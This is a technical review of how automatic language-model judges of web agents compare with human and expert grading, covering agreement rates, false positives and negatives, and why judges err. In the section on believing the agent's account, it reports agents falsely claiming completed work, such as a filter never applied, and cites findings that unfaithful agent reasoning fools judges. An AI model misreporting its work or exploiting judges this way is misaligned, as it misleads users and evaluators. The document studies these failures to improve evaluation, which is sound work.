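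Some of these scores are poor given how often the agents fail. People rejected 72% of Agent-E's attempts and 70% of Browser Use's, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have matched or beaten AgentTrek on both agents and come within about three points of the WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o.

Strictness alone also cannot explain AgentTrek's low agreement with people, although its developers found it stricter than human reviewers. It disagreed with people on 35.7% of Agent-E's attempts, but only 28% of the attempts were successes. Even if it wrongly rejected every success, it must also have passed at least 23 failed attempts, or 7.7% of the total.

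An average can also hide large changes for individual agents. When Autonomous Evaluation used o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, its average agreement with humans barely changed, from 79.4% to 79.5%, but agreement rose by 10 points on Browser Use and fell by 7.5 points on Claude 3.7.

WebJudge-7B has the highest mean agreement with humans, but its small model was trained on attempts by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude 3.5. On the three agents that Xue and colleagues kept out of the training data, its agreement averaged 86.0%, against 84.1% for WebJudge run entirely on o4-mini. The improvement carried over to new agents, at least on this benchmark.

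*WebRetriever* (2026) reports that its judge, NavEval, which runs on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 97.0% agreement on the three weakest open-source agents, SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. WebJudge on GPT-4o averaged 84.7% on the same three. NavEval also uses rules and a record of the web page's requests, so the newer model probably accounts for only part of the gain.

### How the errors divide

An agreement rate doesn't show how often the judge passed failed runs or rejected successful ones. For WebJudge, Xue and colleagues also published the success rate the judge gave each agent, which is enough to work out how many disagreements were of each kind.

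Let A be the agreement rate, J the judge's success rate and H the human one. FP and FN are false positives and false negatives as shares of all attempts. Every disagreement is one or the other, and the success-rate gap is the difference between them:

FP + FN = 1 − A

FP − FN = J − H

Adding the equations and halving gives FP, and subtracting them and halving gives FN:

FP = (1 − A + J − H) / 2

FN = (1 − A − J + H) / 2

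The GPT-4o judge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's attempts and disagreed on 18.2%. It marked 71.8% of attempts as successful, while people marked 61.3%, so its success rate was 10.5 points too high. The judge therefore wrongly passed 14.35% of all attempts and wrongly failed 3.85%. People rejected 38.7% of attempts, so the false positive rate is 14.35 / 38.7, or about 37%. The false negative rate is 3.85 / 61.3, or about 6%.

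The next table shows the same calculation for all six agents, with WebJudge on GPT-4o as the judge. The two error columns give approximate counts out of 300.

| Agent | Human success rate | Judge's success rate | Failures passed | Successes rejected | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 34 | 6 | 16% | 7% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 31 | 11 | 14% | 13% |
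| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 43 | 13 | 21% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 31 | 10 | 14% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 36 | 26 | 28% | 16% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 43 | 12 | 37% | 6% |

GPT-4o overstated every agent's success rate, by 7.8 points on average. The error is too large and too consistent to be random variation between runs of the judge. When Xue and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, the standard deviation of the success rates averaged 1.1 points and was at most 1.8.

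Browser Use and Operator show why agreement needs to be read alongside the success rate. The judge agreed with people on 81.4% of Browser Use's attempts and 81.8% of Operator's, and it passed about 43 failures by each agent. But Browser Use failed 210 times and Operator only 116, so the judge passed 21% of Browser Use's failures and 37% of Operator's. Operator's figure is imprecise because the agent had so few failures (sampling error gives a range of about 28% to 46%), but the figure is still clearly higher than Browser Use's.

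The judge's passes are more reliable for Operator than for Browser Use. People agreed with 80% of the 215 Operator attempts it passed, compared with 64% of the 120 Browser Use attempts. This figure is the judge's precision, which matters most for collecting successful attempts as training data. For detecting failures, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, which is higher for Operator.

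Of the six agents, Claude 3.7 had the lowest agreement between the judge and humans, but also the smallest gap between the human and automatic success rates, at 3.4 points. The judge passed about 36 of the agent's failures and rejected about 26 of its successes, so most of the errors cancelled out in the overall rate. An evaluator who checked only that rate would think the judge was most accurate on Claude 3.7.

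The errors also changed the comparison between agents. GPT-4o ranked the six agents in almost the same order as people did, swapping only SeeAct and Browser Use, which were two tasks apart in the human evaluation. But it exaggerated Operator's lead over Claude 3.7, which was 5 points according to people and 12.1 points according to GPT-4o.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

With o4-mini as the judge model, WebJudge's errors mostly ran in the other direction.

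| Agent | Judge's success rate | Gap from people | Failures passed | Successes rejected | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.0% | −0.7 points | 21 | 23 | 10% | 25% |
| Agent-E | 27.0% | −1.0 points | 19 | 22 | 9% | 26% |
| Browser Use | 26.0% | −4.0 points | 10 | 22 | 5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.0% | −5.0 points | 12 | 27 | 6% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 | 47.3% | −9.0 points | 13 | 40 | 10% | 24% |
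| Operator | 58.3% | −3.0 points | 20 | 29 | 17% | 16% |

Across all six agents, GPT-4o made about 296 errors, passing 218 failed attempts and rejecting 78 successful ones. o4-mini made about 258, passing 95 failed attempts and rejecting 163 successful ones. That is only 38 fewer errors in 1,800 attempts, but GPT-4o overestimated every agent's success rate, while o4-mini underestimated every agent's. Xue and colleagues report an average success-rate gap of 7.8 points for GPT-4o and 3.8 for o4-mini. These averages ignore the sign of each gap, so they do not show this change of direction.

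When judging SeeAct, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often than o4-mini did (86.7% against 85.3%), but it overstated SeeAct's success rate by 9.1 points, while o4-mini's estimate was off by less than one point. Most of GPT-4o's errors were failed attempts that it marked as successes, which inflated the rate. o4-mini passed 21 failed attempts and rejected 23 successful ones, so its errors almost cancelled out.

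*StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar judge based on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. It agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts, or 86.0%, the same rate as GPT-4o on Agent-E. But it passed 7 failures and rejected 14 successes, while GPT-4o, at its Agent-E error rates, would pass about 16 failures and reject about 5 successes in 150 attempts. The Qwen judge therefore understated the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o overstated it by 6.7. *StructAgent* presents the stricter judge as preferable because it avoids inflating published results. That is reasonable, but it means an agent's real success rate is higher than the one reported.

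The same split isn't possible for the other three methods because Xue and colleagues give only agreement rates for them. They say the WebVoyager judge had a high false positive rate but don't give a number.

### Why a check on one agent does not carry over

In the GPT-4o results, the two most successful agents had the highest false positive rates. Six agents are too few to establish a trend, and in the o4-mini results only Operator's rate stands out. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) provides a larger sample from software engineering. It compared the verdicts of three language-model judges with the results of automated tests that determine whether an agent's code change, or patch, works. The comparison covered 35 sets of patches, each for the same 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

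The judges' false positive rates varied widely between agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failed patches from one agent and 69% from another. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range was 7.5% to 95%.

Part of the explanation is that stronger agents fail on harder problems, and the judges were worst at spotting a bad patch when few other agents had solved the same problem. But even after adjusting for the problem, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half.

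These numbers come from patches, so they can't be applied directly to web agents, but the same thing could easily happen on the web. A weak agent may fail by never reaching the right section of a website, which is obvious from the screenshots, while a stronger one may do almost everything correctly and miss one filter. A judge validated on the weak agent would then look more reliable than it is on the stronger one. This is the main reason not to treat WebVoyager's 85.3% as a general accuracy figure, even for the same judge on the same tasks.

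### Human grading of newer agents

Later human checks on Online-Mind2Web cover much better agents. In October 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) reported a success rate of 69.0% for its agent. Three people graded each attempt independently, the majority decided, and the benchmark's organisers validated the results. The graders also had to consider whether the final answer was correct, whereas the original study did not list the final answer among its annotators' evidence.

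*Introducing Navigator* (Yutori, 2025) reports that WebJudge gave the same Gemini agent 57.3%. Yutori reports that its own agent, Navigator, scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge. The human scores were higher by 11.7 points for the Gemini agent and 14.0 for Navigator, much more than the average gap of 3.8 in the original study. If the human and automatic scores cover the same attempts, WebJudge must have rejected at least 17% of the Gemini agent's successes and 18% of Navigator's. The true shares are higher if it also passed some failures.

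With a strict judge, the gap should grow as agents improve, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A better agent produces more successes that the judge can wrongly reject and fewer failures that it can wrongly pass. These two kinds of error roughly cancelled out for SeeAct, but they no longer do for an agent that succeeds on most tasks.

The Ohio State University NLP Group, which created the benchmark, keeps human and automatic scores on separate leaderboards. It recommends o4-mini for automatic grading and tells participants to leave the agent's statements out of the action list, because including them can cause false positives. It has published its human labels for each task so other researchers can test a judge against them.

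Companies now supply much of the human grading. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* describes a service in which several reviewers grade each attempt and a further check resolves disagreements. Participants must submit both a WebJudge score and this human evaluation to enter the leaderboard. They pay $3,500 for a full set of 300 attempts, and part of the fee goes to the Ohio State group.

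The success rates from early 2025 are now far out of date. In *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), Yutori first reported a 94.5% success rate for a newer agent, based on its own evaluation, then raised it to 97.3% in July 2026 after the Ohio State group and Careerflow had checked the results. The two figures differ by about eight tasks, which is also how many tasks the agent failed at 97.3%. Disagreements between human graders hardly mattered when agents failed 200 tasks, but they can now be as large as the number of failures.

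A judge is also harder to test on an agent that rarely fails. A judge that passed every attempt would agree with people 97.3% of the time. With only eight failures, the verdict on each one changes the measured false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points.

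## Expert labels compared with judges and hand-written rules

Most tasks on live websites have no hand-written rules for checking success, so the studies above could compare judges only with people. Benchmarks such as WebArena do have such rules, and *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared them with experts and model judges on the same attempts. A GPT-4o judge and the rules agreed with the experts about equally often, but the judge mostly erred by passing failed attempts, while the rules mostly erred by rejecting successful ones.

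### The attempts and their labels

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. It includes 100 tasks from WebArena and 100 from its companion VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images. Another 18 short tasks come from WorkArena and 100 longer ones from WorkArena++, both set in ServiceNow, a workplace program for IT, personnel and customer records. The other 33 come from AssistantBench, in which agents use live websites to answer questions.

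The team ran the same agent software with four models: GPT-4o (November 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama cannot process images, so the team did not test it on VisualWebArena.

Six experts who research web agents labelled the attempts. They worked from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the website or its accessibility tree when the screenshots were not enough. For each attempt, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unwanted side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on a label.

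A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's attempts at WebArena tasks, and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases. That agent succeeded on 42.3% of the WebArena test tasks. If both annotators judged about that share of attempts successful, chance agreement is about 51%, which gives a good kappa of about 0.78. This is weak evidence of agreement on the other benchmarks, where the experts had to compare product photographs or follow long office workflows.

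### Twelve judges

Lù and colleagues kept 196 trajectories for development and tested twelve judges on the other 1,106. Two judges use the Autonomous Evaluation method with GPT-4o, with the agent's reasoning added to the inputs. A third, the earlier NNetNav judge, uses a model's summaries of how each page changed. The other nine follow a simpler design by Lù and colleagues. Each receives the goal, the action, reasoning and web address at every step, and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It then answers the experts' questions in a single response.

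| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Simple judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Autonomous Evaluation, GPT-4o, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |
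| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision of the twelve judges, but its lead over Claude is too small to matter. Precision varied much more between benchmarks. The same GPT-4o judge scored 94.6% on WorkArena and 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. Part of this gap arises because the agents succeeded in 58% of their WorkArena attempts, which left fewer failures for the judge to mistake for successes.

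### What 70% precision means

Lù and colleagues write that, because no judge exceeded 70% precision, 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked as successful. Other readers could easily repeat this, but it is a mistake. Precision describes only the attempts that the judge passed. The published success rates, precision and recall are enough to recover the counts for the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree:

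| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 245 | 106 | 351 |
| Judge: fail | 50 | 705 | 755 |
| Total | 295 | 811 | 1,106 |

The 106 wrong passes make up 30% of the 351 attempts that the judge passed, but less than 10% of all 1,106 attempts. They are 13% of the 811 failures, which is the false positive rate. The judge put the overall success rate at 31.7%, five points above the experts' 26.7%.

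The 30% figure is the right one for training an agent on the attempts that the judge passes, because that share of the training examples would be failures. Like any precision figure, it would change with the agent's success rate.

The 13% false positive rate may also understate how often the judge wrongly passes attempts that the agent finished. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 attempts in the full collection that hit the step limit before the agent stopped, and the experts had passed only 44 of them. These interrupted attempts account for 70% of failures, and they are probably easier to reject than an attempt that ends in a confident wrong answer. If all 106 wrong passes were finished attempts, the false positive rate on finished attempts would be about 44%. The true rate for these attempts lies between 13% and 44%.

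By the same arithmetic, the rules correctly passed 165 attempts, wrongly passed 32 and rejected 130 successful ones. The rules made 162 errors and the GPT-4o judge made 156, so both agreed with the experts on between 85% and 86% of attempts. But the success rate under the rules was about 18%, nine points below the experts' figure.

### Page text, screenshots or both

Lù and colleagues also tested which view of the final page helps a judge most. They ran this experiment on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, and always included the agent's actions and reasoning in the input. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

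| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 |

The judge had higher precision with the screenshot and higher recall with the tree. Switching from the screenshot to the tree added about 23 correct passes and about 32 wrong ones. Showing the judge both produced a lower F1 than the tree alone, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts it. The differences are only about one point, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

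The recall result is better supported than the precision result, since all four models that Lù and colleagues tested with both kinds of input had higher recall with the tree. The precision result did not hold for GPT-4o, which also had higher precision with the tree.

The last row is the most surprising. Without seeing the final page, the judge still recognised 74% of the successes, and its precision was less than a percentage point lower than with the tree. Like AgentTrek's judge, it relied heavily on the agent's own account. Lù and colleagues describe several failures that a judge marked as successes after accepting what the agent had written.

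### WebJudge's higher precision

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same trajectories with the same version of GPT-4o. Its precision was 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best judge in the original study. WebJudge-7B reached 75.7%, and WebJudge on o4-mini reached 82.0%, close to the hand-written rules' 83.8%.

Xue and colleagues say that the o4-mini version was too conservative and had relatively low recall, but they don't give a figure. Recall can be calculated for WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, because they publish each agent's success rate on those three benchmarks. The three include 934 attempts, of which the experts passed 250.

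| Evaluator | Attempts passed | Precision | Recall | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 305 | 67% | 81% | 102 | 47 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 253 | 72% | 73% | 71 | 68 |
| WebJudge-7B with GPT-4o | 200 | 73% | 58% | 54 | 104 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 150 | 79% | 48% | 31 | 131 |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 159 | 82% | 52% | 29 | 120 |

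With o4-mini, WebJudge rejected more than half of the attempts that the experts had passed. It was strictest on WorkArena++, where it passed 10 of 348 attempts. The experts had passed 52, including nine of those 10. Most of o4-mini's gain in precision came from passing fewer attempts. It made 162 errors in total, compared with 139 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. On Online-Mind2Web, o4-mini was also the stricter judge, but it made fewer errors than GPT-4o.

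As with AgentTrek, such strictness suits a training filter better than a benchmark. WebJudge on GPT-4o estimated the success rate best, passing 253 attempts to the experts' 250. The totals nearly match, but for individual agents and benchmarks the gap averaged 5.9 points, compared with 10.5 for o4-mini and 9.8 for the rules.

### Why rules reject valid work

Like Mind2Web-Live's key nodes, other hand-written rules can fail good attempts that their designers did not foresee. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly replied that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule requires the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park", so the full sentence fails.

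A looser rule could accept any answer that contains those three words, but it would also pass an agent that listed every national park in New England or one that named Acadia only to dismiss it. For every task, the designer has to choose which mistakes to allow before seeing what agents will write. Tasks that end in an action have the same problem. If a user of a classifieds site wants to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone, the agent may find a suitable listing that the rule's author never considered.

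One might expect such errors to be harmless when the aim is only to rank agents, since every agent faces the same rules. In AgentRewardBench they changed the ranking:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o agent, experts | Qwen agent, experts | GPT-4o agent, rules | Qwen agent, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 42.3% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 35.9% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| WorkArena++ | 18.4% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 11.5% |

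The experts scored the GPT-4o agent higher than the Qwen agent on all three benchmarks, but the hand-written rules scored Qwen higher on two and the agents equally on the third. On WebArena, the experts passed 33 of the GPT-4o agent's 78 attempts and the rules passed 20, so the rules must have rejected at least 13 of its successes. The experts passed 26 of Qwen's attempts and the rules passed 23, so the rules must have rejected at least three of Qwen's successes.

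Lù and colleagues do not explain why the rules lowered one agent's score so much more than the other's. A habit of answering in full sentences would be enough to cause the difference on tasks that require an exact text match, but they did not test this. Replacing the rules with their GPT-4o judge would not have restored the experts' ranking on WebArena, because the judge also placed Qwen slightly ahead.

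### Agreement with rules is a different quantity

These errors affect how to read an often-cited result. Jiayi Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4V's verdicts matched WebArena's hand-written tests, which they call the oracle, on 80.6% of tasks. Their two-stage judge, in which GPT-4 makes the decision, matched the tests on 82.1%. No person graded these attempts for the comparison.

In AgentRewardBench, WebArena's rules agreed with the experts on about 77% of 310 attempts. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore have scored about 77% against the rules, lower than GPT-4V's score. The two samples are not directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues graded a weaker agent, which gave the rules fewer successes to reject. Still, a score of about 80% against rules does not imply 80% agreement with people, because either the judge or the rule may be wrong when they differ.

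Pan and colleagues examined 30 mismatches for each judge. For the GPT-4V and GPT-4 judges, they attributed about 30% of the mismatches to ambiguity in the task or its success criteria, and about half to faulty reasoning by the judge.

The 80.6% agreement with the rules is also unimpressive. The agent passed them on about 14% of tasks, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the rules about 86% of the time.

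The same paper reports 90.6% for GPT-4V on Android phone tasks. Unlike the other percentage, this one compares the judge with people, so the two don't show one judge's accuracy on easier and harder tasks.

### When good rules are feasible

Hand-written rules worked much better on WorkArena than on WebArena. On WorkArena, where tasks are short jobs inside a single program, the rules passed 34 of the 37 attempts that the experts passed and none that the experts rejected. On AssistantBench, where the rules score a written answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, they passed one of the eight attempts that the experts passed and three that the experts rejected.

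*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely rules can be used when designers build the tasks around them. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 desktop programs, including browsers, spreadsheets and the 3D-modelling program Blender. An AI system writes both the tasks and the code that checks them. The code reads saved files, databases and the program's internal state, and makes an average of 6.9 checks per task.

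One study compared human grades of completed attempts at 120 tasks with the results of coded checks and the grades of a model judge. The human graders and the model judge used the same checklist. The judge first read the agent's actions and reasoning to find the most relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more.

| | Coded checks | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
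| Same verdict as people on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Same verdict on individual checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The judge is at a disadvantage partly because it can miss small details. In one example, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into the first. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but code that reads the spreadsheet finds the second cell empty. The judge can also miss an error message that has scrolled out of view in a terminal window.

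The AI system's first checks were not this good. On the same 120 tasks, an earlier version agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only about six points more than the judge. Wei and colleagues improved the checks by running an agent on 450 practice tasks and having a model grade the results. The model and the checks disagreed on 159 of them, and the team traced 76 of the disagreements to faulty checks. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of them.

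One of those faults caused a sensible rule to fail correct work. An agent had to import three photographs into darktable, a photo-editing program, then tag and rate them. It did everything, but the check looked for the tag in the wrong database file and marked four of the ten items as failed. The model judge exposed the bug, so even here some of the rules' accuracy comes from using a judge.

The tasks in the comparison also suited rules, because Wei and colleagues kept only those whose results code could inspect and left out 17 that needed a visual judgment. In a diagram, for instance, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect the boxes.

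Good hand-written rules are most feasible when success is a change in stored data, the designer can read that data, and someone has tested the rules on real attempts. On a live shopping site, an evaluator can see the address and the page but not the shop's database, and the site may change. Running a private copy of the website, as WebArena does, solves both problems, but it does not help when an agent can word an answer in many ways. For such tasks, code could check the stored data and a model could check the wording. Wei and colleagues propose a similar combination for tasks that depend on visual layout.

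### Disputed expert labels

All the AgentRewardBench figures above treat the experts' labels as correct. Rosset and colleagues, who are mostly at Microsoft and were developing their own judge and benchmark, disputed some of those labels. Their reviewer rejected 8 (27%) of 30 attempts that the experts had passed, all of which the agent had ended within its step limit.

In the example Rosset and colleagues publish, the agent had to open the listing whose picture is a desktop screenshot. It opened a listing for a spring mattress, whose picture is a phone screenshot. The experts had accepted this result, but Rosset and colleagues consider it a plain error, and their reading of the task seems right.

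The other seven cases are harder to assess without the details. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines, under which an attempt fails if the agent invents a fact or adds something unrequested to a shopping basket. The experts recorded side effects separately, so they could still count an attempt with an unwanted side effect as a success. Some of the rejections may therefore come from a stricter definition of success. With only 30 cases, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 14% to 44% because of sampling error.

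A 27% rejection rate is compatible with the 89.3% agreement that Lù and colleagues report because the first is a share of successes and the second is a share of all attempts. The GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of its WebArena tasks, and 27% of those successes is 11% of all its attempts. The two original annotators also disagreed on about 11% of attempts.

If 27% of the 295 attempts labeled as successes in the test set were really failures, about 79 labels would change. The GPT-4o judge's precision would drop from 69.8% to about 51% if those attempts were spread evenly over the successes it passed and those it rejected. Its precision would be 62% if as many of them as possible were attempts it had rejected, and 47% if it had passed them all. With an even spread, the hand-written rules' precision would fall from 83.8% to about 61%.

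These are estimates of how much the labels matter, and they should not replace the published figures. The check covered only attempts that the experts had passed, so it could only reduce the number of successes. Nobody has similarly checked the 811 failures. If some of those were really successes, a few of the judge's 106 wrong passes would be correct, and precision would rise again.

People may miss failures more often than successes. In a separate exercise, Rosset and colleagues had annotators grade attempts, then showed them the verdicts and reasoning of the team's own judge. The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, although one described going back to the screenshots and finding that the evidence was missing.

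The dispute also affects the comparison between judges, because a strict judge scores worse when the labels are too generous. Some of the 131 successes that WebJudge on o4-mini rejected may have been failures that the experts overlooked. If 27% of the 250 successes in that comparison were mislabelled and o4-mini rejected them all, its recall would rise from 48% to 65%. Even on that most favourable assumption, it would still have rejected about a third of the real successes.

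## Why judges get verdicts wrong

Most of what researchers know about the causes of wrong verdicts comes from reading individual cases. Lù and colleagues described four mistakes a GPT-4o judge made on AgentRewardBench, with extracts from its explanations. Xue and colleagues published two final answers from Online-Mind2Web that made unsupported claims. Both teams chose cases that illustrate a type of error, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common each cause is.

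The closest thing to a count of causes comes from a small 2024 sample. Jiayi Pan and colleagues attributed about half of GPT-4V's mismatches with WebArena's rules to faulty reasoning, a broad label that could cover several of the causes below, and only about 5% to misread screenshots. They also checked verdicts that matched the rules and found incorrect reasoning in about 10% of them. A judge's explanation is therefore useful evidence about a mistake, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict.

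### Believing the agent's account

In one WorkArena++ task, the user asked the agent to filter a list by a unique ID. The agent tried several times without success, then wrote that it had applied the filter. The GPT-4o judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the attempt, although the list was unfiltered.

An agent's account can also be wrong because the agent misread the page. A user wanted the product page for the item in the second row and second column of a grid. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-VL, opened the page for an energy drink, the second item in the first row, but its reasoning placed the drink in the second row. The judge accepted this. Lù and colleagues point out that a judge without screenshots is vulnerable to this kind of mistake. A screenshot of the final page would probably not have helped, because the judge needed to see the grid and the agent had already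 left it for the product's page.

The two cases from Online-Mind2Web concern the final answer. In the CarMax search, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as near Kentwood, Michigan. In the other case, the user wanted the most recent full-time medical health and safety jobs requiring one to three years' experience, and Browser Use presented its list as the most recent without sorting the jobs.

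These two answers need different checks. The CarMax answer contradicts the page, so a judge that prioritizes screenshots over the agent's words can catch it. The jobs answer might be true, and no screenshot contradicts it. The WebVoyager prompt instructs the judge to accept the answer on anything the screenshots do not show, so a judge could pass this attempt by following its instructions.

Rosset and colleagues use a stricter standard. An answer fails if it contradicts a screenshot, if it has no evidence behind it, or if the agent did not look at everything it needed to. For example, an agent fails if it names the top ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions. Even plain contradictions can be easy to miss. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave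 2.8%.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web, computer and robot tasks, and found a strong tendency to approve what the agent had done, which it calls "agreement bias". It reports that giving the judge more computation did not remove this bias. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that unfaithful agent reasoning alone can sharply raise judges' false positives.

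One remedy is to withhold the agent's reasoning, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, adding the reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged at 83.8%. Withholding the final answer is more harmful, because the judge then cannot check what the agent told the user.

Another remedy is to have the judge describe what success would look like before it evaluates the attempt. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, this improved failure detection by 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by 14. Rosset and colleagues found that when a single model call both wrote the success criteria and scored them, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They now have the model write the criteria from the task alone.

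WebJudge also lists the requirements before judging, and it requires a filter to have a visible effect. Its published precision and recall with GPT-4o on WorkArena++ imply that it passed 8 failed attempts and recognised 24 successes, compared with 17 and 29 for the simple GPT-4o judge that read the accessibility tree. WebJudge received the agent's reasoning in this test, so the reduction in wrong passes must have come from other parts of the method.

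### Missing part of the instruction

A VisualWebArena user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, Cocoa Puffs, and added it to the basket, but stopped without buying it. The GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, and marked the attempt as successful.

When an agent does almost everything right but never places the order, no error message or wrong product appears on the screen. To catch the failure, the judge has to notice that there is no order confirmation.

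Stronger agents may produce more of these near misses. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's failures were filtering or sorting errors. In one, the user wanted used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, and Operator set the range to 2001 to 2012. The resulting page looks right apart from one digit. Near misses like this may partly explain why GPT-4o passed a larger share of Operator's failures than of other agents'.

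Human annotators make the same mistake. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues graded a search for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator was inclined to trust the result. The automatic judge found a cheaper car visible in the list. The same annotator also credited an agent for naming the services at a UPS collection point because they sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them.

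The usual remedy is to split the task into separate requirements and check each one against the evidence, as WebJudge does with its key points. WebJudge's prompt also includes a warning that some tasks require the agent to submit something. A list of requirements only helps if it preserves the meaning of the task. If "buy" becomes "find" in the list, the judge will make the same mistake with more confidence. Rosset and colleagues used an AI research agent to revise their system's prompts, and the agent added a rule against such substitutions. The rule's example was that the number of people who work remotely is not the same as the number of remote job postings.

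### Overlooking a misused action

Another user wanted the minimum driving time from the Animal Rescue League of Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent found the route and the time appeared on the screen, but the agent then reported the task as infeasible, so the user got no answer. The GPT-4o judge noted that the travel time was visible, ignored the final action, and marked the attempt as successful.

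The judge seems to have assessed whether the agent found the information, not whether the user received it. Its prompt may have contributed to this by listing the agent's actions without explaining what each one does, so the model had to infer that the last action cancelled the others.

A judge can avoid this error by checking each action and then checking what the user received. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested step-by-step checking on a simulated customer-support desk, using correct runs and copies of them with one fault inserted. Four kinds of fault did not change the final reply. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. Its input was identical for the faulty and correct versions, so it could not distinguish them and flagged both equally often. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged every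 one of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Real websites are harder to check than a scripted support desk, so a judge of web agents is unlikely to match this perfect score. The testing method would still be useful for web judges. If a judge rejects many attempts with a particular fault, evaluators also need to know how often it rejects the same attempts without the fault.

### Losing evidence in long attempts

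Xue and colleagues compared automatic judges' agreement with people across Operator attempts of different lengths. They report that agreement declined significantly as attempts took more steps for the WebVoyager judge and Autonomous Evaluation, but remained relatively high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps.

The proposed explanation differs for each decline. Autonomous Evaluation receives only the final screenshot, and in longer attempts more of the evidence is on earlier pages. The WebVoyager judge receives so many screenshots that the model struggles to use them. In the version that Rosset and colleagues describe, the judge keeps only the last 30 screenshots by default, so it may never see a filter that the agent set at step 20 of 100.

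Length may not be the whole explanation, because Operator took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones. Long attempts therefore include a larger share of failures, which lenient judges are worse at recognising. On Operator's attempts, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 6%. At those rates, agreement would be 88% if 80% of attempts succeeded and 75% if 40% did, even if the judge saw all the evidence equally well in both cases. A more lenient judge would lose even more agreement, which could account for part of WebJudge's advantage. To separate the effect of length from that of the failure rate, researchers would have to report error rates for successes and failures at each length.

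*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* gives more direct evidence that the choice of screenshots matters, because it showed judges the same phone-agent attempts in three different ways. All three cost about the same to run.

| Screenshots shown to the judge | GPT-5-mini accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16, at 1/4 resolution | 91.2% | 86.5% |
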